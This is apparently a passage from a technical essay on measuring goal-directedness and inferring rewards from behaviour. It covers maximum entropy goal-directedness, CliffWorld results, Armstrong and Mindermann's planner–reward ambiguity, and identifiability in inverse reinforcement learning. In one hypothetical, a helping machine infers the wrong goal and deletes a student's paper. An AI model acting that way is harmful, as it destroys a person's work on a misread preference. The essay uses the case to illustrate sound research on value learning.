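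The argument for the bound requires a planner that a computer can run. The post's exact definition doesn't provide one, because it defines optimal actions using expectations under Solomonoff's prior, which no computer can calculate. The argument therefore doesn't limit the margin under that definition, but we couldn't calculate that margin either. If we replace Solomonoff's prior with something computable and allow unlimited planning time, the planner becomes an ordinary program and the bound applies. Penalising running time could allow larger margins again, because a short planner may be very slow, while a fast system with the same behaviour may need a long program.

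The telos margin also requires the behaviour to be exactly optimal for the utility function. The mouse missed the cheese 20 times, so getting the cheese doesn't qualify as its goal, which leaves only functions that are indifferent to the misses or list them. AlphaGo's policy network makes mistakes too. A utility function that made all its moves optimal would have to account for every mistake, which might take almost as many bits as describing the network itself. The network could then have a small telos margin, even though "it wants to win" is a much more useful description than a list of its weights.

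## Limiting what a goal may refer to

The comparisons in the previous section let a goal refer to anything, including the system's own moves, and rely on a penalty to keep goals tailored to the behaviour from scoring best. We can instead forbid goals about the system's own moves. This rule would allow "get the cheese", which concerns how a trial ends, and exclude "go left on trial 37". According to MacDermott and colleagues, any measure of goal-directedness has to stop objectives from overfitting to a policy, either by restricting the variables an objective depends on or by penalising its complexity.

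### Rewards for states of the world

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post on an AI safety forum, Kosoy (2019) suggests restricting reward functions to those that depend only on the current state of the environment, which she calls "instrumental". She defines a state by how the environment would respond to every possible course of action, so two states that no experiment could tell apart must have the same reward. She proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward.

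A "semi-instrumental" reward function can also depend on the history so far. Tailor-made objectives are semi-instrumental, so being optimal for a function of this kind doesn't distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. Kosoy thinks being optimal for an instrumental function is a better model of goal-directed behaviour. She writes that it "seems like a stronger condition", but doesn't calculate how much behaviour it excludes.

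How much this limit excludes depends on the environment. If the mouse's trials are identical except for the position of the cheese, an instrumental function can't reward reaching the cheese on trial 37 and punish it on trial 38. But a clock on the wall would give each trial its own states, as numbering the trials did in Ng and Russell's method, and the tailor-made list would again be possible.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

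Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given objective. To calculate it, we first draw a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. For the mouse, the position of the cheese affects the move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. We then choose which variables count as decisions and which outcomes the objective may depend on.

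Like Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues need a model of how a system pursues its objective. For each achievable level of expected reward, they pick the highest-entropy policy that achieves exactly that level, meaning the one whose actions are least predictable on average. The resulting model policies range from incompetent to perfect, so a system needn't be optimal to count as goal-directed.

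The maximum entropy rule is meant to assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. Suppose we know only that the mouse gets the cheese on 80% of trials. One policy with this success rate always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right. Another finds it 80% of the time on both sides. The lopsided policy has an entropy of 0.34 and the even one 0.50, so the rule selects the even one. Wanting cheese gives the mouse no reason to do better on the left, so a model that included such a difference would add an unsupported assumption.

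The definition is

MEG(*π*, *U*) = the maximum, over the model policies *m* for *U*, of E[Σ (ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*N*))].

Here *π* is the system's policy and *U* is the objective. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each decision, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it can observe, and *N* is the number of actions available. E is the average over what happens when the system follows *π*. MEG is the expected log probability that the best model assigns to the system's actions, minus the log probability they would have under uniform guessing. It uses natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

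For a single decision, the model policies have a simple form. The probability of an action *d* is proportional to

e^(*β* × expected reward of *d*),

where *β* is a number called the rationality parameter. At *β* = 0 the model chooses at random, and as *β* grows it almost always takes the best action. When there are more than two actions, costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. This makes the model more realistic than that of Orseau and colleagues, in which all mistakes are equally likely.

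### The mouse with one decision

Take the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues describe, which goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and an objective that gives +1 for the cheese and −1 otherwise. The model goes towards the cheese with probability

e^*β* / (e^*β* + e^−*β*).

This equals 0.8 when e^(2*β*) = 4, so *β* = ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected log probability of the mouse's move under this model is

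0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and under uniform guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69 nats.

The 0.19 nats per trial equal 0.278 bits, or 27.8 bits over 100 trials. This is how much shorter the code for the mouse's record becomes, from 100 bits when its choices are treated as chance to 72.2 bits with the best error rate. So for the mouse, MEG is the saving in code length before subtracting the penalty for complexity.

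We can also estimate MEG from recorded trajectories by averaging over the record instead of over the policy. This estimate is slightly too high on average, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. The excess arises because we fit *β* to the same moves that we then score, which is the problem AIC corrects for, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

### Scale, bounds and influence

Multiplying an objective by a nonzero constant *a*, or adding a constant *b* to it, doesn't change MEG. Every policy with expected reward *u* now has expected reward *au* + *b*, so policies that had equal expected reward still do, and the set of model policies stays the same. This also holds if *a* is negative, so a goal and its exact opposite get the same score.

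Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning lack this property if we insert an objective directly into their formula for behaviour, because this in effect fixes *β* at 1. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the expected log probability is then −0.13 with rewards of ±1 and −0.018 with rewards of ±2, though the goal is the same. For the mouse that goes there 80% of the time, doubling the rewards makes the prediction worse than chance, because the formula now gives misses almost no probability.

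MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is one of the model policies. Its maximum is the sum of ln *N* over the decisions, since no log probability can exceed 0. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one for the objective. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and actions, because a larger problem gives the system more chances to show what it is pursuing.

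If a system can't affect an outcome, its MEG for any objective about that outcome is 0. Suppose we propose that the mouse wants it to rain. Every policy gives the same chance of rain, and so the same expected reward, and the one with the highest entropy is the uniform policy. The proposed goal therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance. A constant objective also gets 0, for the same reason. This excludes goals that would fit any behaviour, and we don't have to measure their length to do it.

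### Many decisions in a row

When a system makes several decisions, each action also affects what it can earn later. The model then replaces the expected reward of an action with a value *Q*, which MacDermott and colleagues calculate backwards from the last step:

*Q*(now) = the average of [reward now + (1/*β*) ln Σ e^(*β* × *Q*(next))],

where the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. The logarithm is a softened maximum. As *β* grows, it approaches the value of the best next action.

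To find the best *β*, their algorithm starts with a guess and compares the system's expected reward with the model's. It raises *β* if the system earns more than the model and lowers it if the system earns less. In our example the mouse earns 0.6 on average, and a model with *β* = 0 earns 0, so *β* rises until it reaches ln 2, where the model also earns 0.6. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at the wrong value.

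If we don't know the objective, we can define MEG as the highest score that any objective in a chosen class achieves. When the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves three objectives to try: preferring the cheese, preferring to miss it, and not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the objective with a neural network and adjust it together with *β*. This search can miss the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound.

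### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and on each step wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best reward that a network with one hidden layer of 256 units could find. The network's rewards depended only on the agent's location, not its actions.

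In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability *ε* and the best action otherwise.

| Random actions (*ε*) | MEG for the true reward, nats | MEG for the best reward found, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

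Both scores fall almost to zero as the agent's behaviour approaches chance, so the network couldn't find a reward that made nearly random behaviour look purposeful. A restriction on goals is meant to rule out such tailor-made rewards.

The gap between the columns shows that, at *ε* = 0.1, the true reward predicts the agent's behaviour far less well than another reward does, even though the agent takes the best action for the true reward at least nine times out of ten. One likely reason is that the model gives serious errors a low probability, but this agent is as likely to take a disastrous random action as a harmless one. The network can learn a reward that makes the cliff less bad, and the same errors then become easier to predict. So the goal with the highest MEG may not be the goal the experimenters gave the agent.

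In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, with the squares running along the top row and down the last column. They measured MEG for the optimal policy at each goal size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward, nats | MEG for the best reward found, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
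| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward falls by more than half between one square and three, though it rises a little at four. The proposed explanation is that more policies can reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. With one square, the best reward the search found scores lower than the true one, so the search can miss a better reward.

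The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than a reward for the whole region, because fewer policies do well on the narrower reward. But the agent doesn't prefer those squares to the others in the region, and goes to them only because they are the easiest to reach.

This result resembles the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which someone shoots first and then draws a target around the bullet hole. A smaller target makes the shot look better, and MEG has no penalty for choosing a narrower goal. Adding a penalty for the length of a goal's description could offset some of this advantage if specifying the nearest squares took more bits than specifying the whole region.

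### What the choice of outcomes decides

If we exclude goals about actions, we don't have to choose a programming language or a code for goals, but we still have to choose which outcomes a goal may refer to. The table shows MEG in bits per trial for three mice under different choices of outcomes.

| Outcomes allowed | Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Always goes left | Moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
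| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Which end it reaches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which end it reaches and where the cheese was | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half of the time, so it seems to have no goal if we consider only the cheese. A cheese-seeking mouse also seems aimless if we consider only which end it reaches. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

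The bottom row of the table avoids these misses by allowing more goals, but it also gives the maximum to every mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation. With enough outcomes to choose from, a goal can specify the actions without mentioning them. In the corridor, naming the end that the mouse reaches amounts to naming its move. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be similarly uninformative, because any fixed way of writing is optimal for some objective about the text.

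A goal that mentions only cheese can still overfit if it may treat each trial's cheese separately. It can then reward missing the cheese on exactly the 20 trials when the mouse missed it. Such a goal is equivalent to the tailor-made list, and it saves all 100 bits.

If we allow goals to depend only on the total number of pieces, a goal of getting exactly 80 still fits the record better than a goal of getting as many as possible. The maximum entropy model for exactly 80 gives equal probability to every record with 80 hits, so specifying the record takes 68.9 bits. This saves 31.1 bits, compared with 27.8 for the goal of getting as many as possible. We would believe in the goal of exactly 80 only if we had a reason to pick that number before the trials.

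Counting code length removes this advantage. Naming one of the 101 possible totals takes 6.7 bits, so the saving falls to 24.5 bits, the same as for the plain cheese explanation with its error rate included. Restricting the outcomes therefore works well with a complexity penalty, but is enough alone only if we keep the class of goals small.

The choice of outcomes plays the role that prior probabilities played earlier. Listing only the cheese is like giving every other goal a probability of zero. We must also choose the outcomes before seeing the behaviour, just as we must fix a code beforehand. Someone who measures MEG for 20 outcomes and reports only the highest has done the kind of search that made random mice look purposeful under BIC.

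The restriction also excludes some real goals. A dancer may want to perform certain steps in a certain order, and our mouse may want to make the moves on its trainer's sealed list. A rule against goals about actions excludes these, however strong the evidence for them, unless we add the moves to the list of outcomes.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures like MEG give odd results in some cases and depend on how we formalise goals and agents. MEG's definition already deals with several of these cases.

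Suppose the mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. MEG for the cheese is then 0, because the mouse can't affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard say that no strategy is better than any other in this maze, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, and any agent counts as pursuing anything outside its influence. In a footnote, they respond to the score of 0 by pointing out that it is also the highest possible in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't make the measure too permissive, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence for the goal.

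MEG can still miss a goal that an agent has. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the maze for cheese that isn't there, and its MEG for getting cheese would still be 0. To detect this goal, we would have to include what the mouse believes or put some cheese in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and accept that the result about influence may already cover it.

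They then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the result about influence applies, since the mouse makes choices that lead to different states of equal value. MacDermott and colleagues' statement of the result requires that the diagram contain no path from the decision to the outcome, and here we might well draw one. With or without that path, if every policy ends in the black hole, MEG is 0 by definition, because all policies earn the same reward and the only model policy is the uniform one. The score could be positive for another outcome, such as how long the mouse survives, but that would be evidence for a different goal.

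Rajcic and Søgaard also want a measure to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. MEG does this only partly. It allows for every level of success, but it gives the same 0.19 nats to a mouse that strongly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell as to one that wants cheese only weakly but has a perfect sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures a system's capabilities and then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with them.

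The granularity of goals raises a harder objection. A system would make the same moves in the corridor whether it wanted this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or an end to hunger, so MEG can't separate these goals either. More generally, we can add another condition to any goal we state and ask whether the system wants that too.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect its later hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its MEG for getting the cheese is at least as high as its MEG for avoiding hunger. For any objective about hunger, we can give the cheese a value equal to the average reward it leads to, and every policy then earns the same expected reward as before. Any model policy for the hunger goal is therefore also a model policy for some cheese goal. In practice, this lets us look for a distant goal by measuring MEG for nearer outcomes. But it also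 means that MEG can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, so the objection stands. The same problem appears in CliffWorld, where MEG was higher for the nearest squares than for the whole goal region.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice can each smell the cheese and observe the other's decision while making their own. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the definition doesn't allow. Game theory can handle such cases, but only if we assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may expect it to make that judgment.

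We can avoid the loop if each mouse reacts only to what the other has already done. We can then treat one mouse as part of the other's environment and calculate MEG as usual. This assumes that the mouse treated as environment follows a fixed rule, which is reasonable for a simple opponent but fails if that mouse would change its strategy once it understood the other's. The definition therefore resolves the objection only for some pairs of mice.

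### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". They argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that several interpretations of the same system may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend simulating systems in realistic settings and observing how patterns of behaviour develop, without first deciding what the goals are.

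They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and a system's activity while it works may be easier to interpret than its weights. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with activity. They had a language model navigate to a goal square in a grid, and from its activations they could decode a rough map that included its own position and the goal's.

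*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry about interpretation by arguing that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate objectives. This seems right, but only within limits. Two people who agree on the outcomes, the objectives and the environment will calculate the same MEG for a policy, regardless of their other views. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they don't oppose using such measures as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings.

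But people may disagree about which outcomes to list, and MEG can't settle that. In some of the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, there was a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards it. Someone who lists only the goal square as an outcome will treat these steps as errors, while someone who also lists the key may conclude that getting it was one of the model's goals.

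## Telling goals from mistakes: where simplicity does not help

We can explain any action either by what a system wants or by how it goes wrong, including a language model's step towards a useless key and each of the mouse's 20 misses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't tell goals from mistakes by preferring short descriptions.

### Behaviour as planner plus reward

They split a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward *R* gives a number to each action in each state. The planner *p* turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy *π* if

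*p*(*R*) = *π*.

The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out which compatible pair is the right one.

Without further assumptions, every reward is compatible with every policy. For any reward *R* and policy *π*, we can choose a planner *p* that outputs *π* whatever reward it receives, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. Ng and Russell could exclude some rewards with their inequalities only because they assumed an optimal planner.

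This matters to anyone who wants to help the person. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best policy's. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. This is because the best policy for −*R* is the worst for *R*, so the helper's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. At least one of them must be half the gap or more. A helper who has no idea whether the mouse loves or hates cheese can do no better than to give it cheese half of the time.

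### Three short explanations

Learning theorists often escape results of this kind by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which are compatible with any policy but don't help us understand it. For the mouse, these would be:

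| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: makes the observed moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The mouse wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed move, 0 for any other | The mouse wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed move, 0 for any other | The mouse wants to do anything else and always fails |

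The indifferent planner is a device description with an unused goal attached. The greedy planner's reward is the tailor-made objective. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both the planner and the reward negated.

The proof that these pairs are short begins with the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is. Suppose its program takes *m* bits. We can extend this program so that it applies the planner to the reward, which gives *π*, and then builds a degenerate pair from *π*. Both steps take a fixed number of instructions, so

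length of each degenerate pair ≤ *m* + *c*,

where *c* is the number of bits for the extra instructions. It doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language "*c*-reasonable" if conversions of this kind never add more than *c* bits.

The mouse's list took 100 bits earlier only because we gave every list a codeword of the same length. If we instead describe it as the cheese's positions with 20 of them reversed, it takes about 75.5 bits, plus a few more to turn the list into a reward. We can therefore shorten the description of a tailor-made goal by using any regularity that the cheese explanation uses. The short description shows that the regularity is real, but not whether it belongs to the mouse's goal or to the mechanism that moves the mouse.

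### The opposite goal

For every planner *p*, there is a planner −*p* that treats each reward as *p* would treat its opposite, so (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*.

If a reward and a planner together are compatible with someone's behaviour, so are the opposite reward and a planner that makes the opposite mistakes. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner takes only a few bits, and doing it again restores the original pair, so the description lengths of the two pairs differ by at most a small constant *c*. This holds for every compatible pair, including the right one.

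Our 100 trials illustrate the same symmetry, although Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss the mouse and their policies don't randomise. One explanation is that the mouse wants the cheese and errs 20% of the time. Another is that it wants to avoid the cheese and errs 80% of the time. If we weight all error rates from 0 to 1 equally, encoding the moves takes 75.5 bits under either goal. Every other record the mouse could have produced is also as probable under one goal as under the other, so more trials wouldn't help us tell the goals apart.

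We can break the tie by requiring an error rate below one half. With equal weights on the rates from 0 to 0.5, the moves take 74.5 bits to encode if the mouse wants the cheese and 105.9 if it wants to avoid it. The odds in favour of wanting cheese go from even to about three billion to one. But this requirement is an assumption about the mouse's rationality that the moves don't support, and it could be false. If a draught carried the smell of the cheese to the wrong end of the corridor, a mouse that wanted cheese and followed its nose would go the wrong way on most trials, and we would wrongly conclude that it wanted to avoid the cheese.

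### Is the right explanation longer?

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but a simplicity prior could still favour the right pair. If the right pair were the shortest and *c* were 20 bits, the prior could favour it over each degenerate pair by up to a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest compatible pair, and they give qualitative arguments for this. They can't prove it because nobody has defined "reasonable" exactly, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the problem by itself.

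Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. By contrast, the indifferent and greedy pairs imply no mistakes, and the anti-greedy pair implies the same mistake at every step.

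This information makes the pair longer only if we can't calculate it from the policy with a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can, because judgements about rationality vary even when the behaviour is the same. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have tried to analyse human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method.

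These arguments make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest description must be long. Perhaps that description combines something like our goals with something like our biases, in which case the reasonable pair could be the shortest. Nobody has found a simple method, but this is only weak evidence against the possibility, since people took thousands of years to find the laws of physics.

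A referee for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, raised a similar concern about an earlier version. That version assumed that describing a person's biases would take over 5*C* bits more than describing the policy, where *C* was a constant like *c*. The referee thought this assumption was strong and had too little support, and noted that if *C* were large, a huge number of pairs would be as short as the degenerate ones. After reading the reply to the reviews, the referee found the case for complex biases convincing.

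Another objection is that the argument would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. We could explain everything that happens with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists all events, and this explanation would be only slightly longer than the best theory. If we only want predictions, such explanations do no harm, either in physics or for behaviour. But a physicist can test a law on other starting states, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. It remains unclear which part of the behaviour a helper should promote and which part it should correct.

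### What the result assumes

Assuming a fully known policy makes the result stronger, since an observer with only a finite record of behaviour knows less. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities about rewards, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between goals and mistakes, because an arbitrary planner can make different mistakes in each environment.

The assumption that the language is reasonable limits the result more. As with the mouse's list, we could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but only if we already knew that pair.

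Penalising running time, as the speed prior does, doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this slowdown by letting the planner read the reward's program, detect that it contains a policy, and run that policy directly.

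Penalising only the reward would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner would favour the greedy pair. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but we could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

We can't tell goals from mistakes just by adding what people say about themselves, because speaking is also an action and the policy already includes it. Suppose someone watching television says "I ought to be exercising". If their planner makes them report their goals honestly, watching television would be a mistake by their own standards. But another planner makes people say whatever impresses others, and then they may not want to exercise at all. We need a reason to prefer the honest planner before we can infer anything about the goal from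 what they say.

Watching several agents does not automatically solve the problem either. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds as well as possible to another player's policy. Even though the planner is known, observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover the responding player's exact reward. The paper therefore looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same responses.

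### Normative assumptions

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. For example, we normally assume that someone who fails at an achievable task didn't want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

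In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

*P*(*π* | *R*) = the sum, over planners *p*, of *P*(*π* | *R*, *p*) × *P*(*p*).

To calculate this, we need a prior over planners. Our requirement that the mouse err less than half the time was one such prior.

A wrong assumption about a person's biases can lead to absurd conclusions about their goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after losing sleep. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes instead that people give too much weight to the near future might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help could then delete the paper so the student could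 enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the mistakes from many tasks

Shah and colleagues try to learn a person's planner from data. They assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they penalise complicated planners. A planner that has to work for many tasks can't just repeat the moves from one of them. But this doesn't rule out the opposite goal, because someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative in every task. They therefore add one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know the person's reward in some of the tasks.

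They tested both on simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some agents were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or overcautious, and some also acted with random noise. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing it. Averaged over all agents, learning the planner from tasks with known rewards gave 89.5% of the maximum, and learning it from a nearly optimal starting point gave 86.4%. Assuming that the agents were optimal gave 67.0%, and assuming standard random noise gave 79.7%.

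The results for agents that really were optimal show how far prediction and goal inference can come apart. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted these agents' actions after the walls had moved:

| How the method models the planner | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a nearly exact model | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
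| Learns it, starting from a nearly optimal planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns it without that starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the bottom row predicted the actions best but learned almost nothing about the goal. The reward it learned worked with its own planner but was useless to any other. The method in the top row predicted the actions less well but learned more about the goal. The prediction percentages are hard to interpret, though, because several actions are often equally good.

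The top row also shows that learning the planner recovered considerably less of the reward than using a nearly exact model of it. Shah and colleagues conclude that for the time being we need something between learning every bias from data and assuming specific ones. Knowing the bias can even help us infer the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent always moves away from a hole, so its moves don't reveal which of two rewards it values more. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the one it values more.

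### Evidence from inside the system

Looking at how a system reaches its decisions can distinguish between goals that fit its policy equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may be trying to win money and judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may be trying to flatter him by letting him win and judging his hand by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

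Suppose we could read the program that Alice follows. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Both programs make the same call, but they suggest different goals.

This only works if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the parts of a brain have no names. The evidence also depends on a view about what makes an internal quantity a goal, which is a normative assumption. Still, that assumption is more specific than "the mouse usually succeeds", and we can test some of it by checking what each part responds to.

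### What remains unknown when we know the planner

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that even if we accept an assumption about the planner and have unlimited data, many rewards may still fit equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which rewards remain for the planners that researchers use most, including the optimal planner and the Boltzmann planner. The Boltzmann planner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(*β* × value), as in the model of the mouse with one decision. They do the same for maximum entropy planners.

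With a Boltzmann planner, we can change the reward by "potential shaping" without affecting behaviour. We choose any number *Φ*(*s*) for each state and define

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (the average of *Φ* over the next states) − *Φ*(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving.

For example, suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for moving to the cheese and 0 for moving to the empty end, with *γ* = 0.9. Let *Φ* be 5 at the empty end and 0 elsewhere. Moving to the empty end now adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so the mouse behaves as before, but judging by the new rewards, it seems to love going to the empty end and hate leaving.

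If the reward depends on where an action leads, we can also move reward between the action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards compatible with a Boltzmann planner differ only in these two ways. These rewards all rank policies in the same order in the environment where we observed the behaviour, so the ambiguity is harmless there. We learn less from an optimal planner, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but usually not how the others compare.

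Later work finds the same limit in other settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards for situations the agent never reaches also cannot be determined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves those probabilities unchanged. Researchers can select one reward by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero, but this gives them no further evidence about which reward the agent has.

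The choice of reward matters when we use it under different conditions. If we keep the mouse's altered reward but reduce *γ* to 0.5, the bonus for going to the empty end is still 4.5, but the later penalty shrinks to −2.5. The empty end is now worth 2 and the cheese only 1. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor, however small, some pairs of compatible rewards are as far apart as a reward and its opposite, the maximum distance under their measure. They assume only that actions can affect what happens next. A small change in how the environment responds to actions has the same effect.

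These are worst cases, and a complexity penalty would often exclude them because stating *Φ* takes extra bits. Here it would favour the plain preference for cheese. Simplicity can therefore help us choose between rewards once we have fixed the planner, provided the true reward is simple.

Economists face a wider version of the problem, in which they don't know the agent's beliefs or discount factor either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a policy can determine the reward, beliefs and discount factor together, and describes restrictions that help. For instance, if we assume that a serving player wants to win the game, we can treat the reward as known and infer the player's beliefs from their choices. Shah and colleagues likewise used tasks with known rewards to learn a planner.

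### When the assumed planner is wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly, so we also need to know which errors in the assumption are harmless. The Boltzmann planner tolerates a wrong value of *β*. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, we can infer only that

*β* × (reward for the cheese − reward for the empty end) = ln 4.

If we assume half the correct *β*, we infer twice the correct difference in reward, but we still infer a higher reward for the cheese. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same relation for an expert whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes. A negative *β* would reverse the sign of the difference and give us the opposite goal, which we exclude by assuming that *β* is positive.

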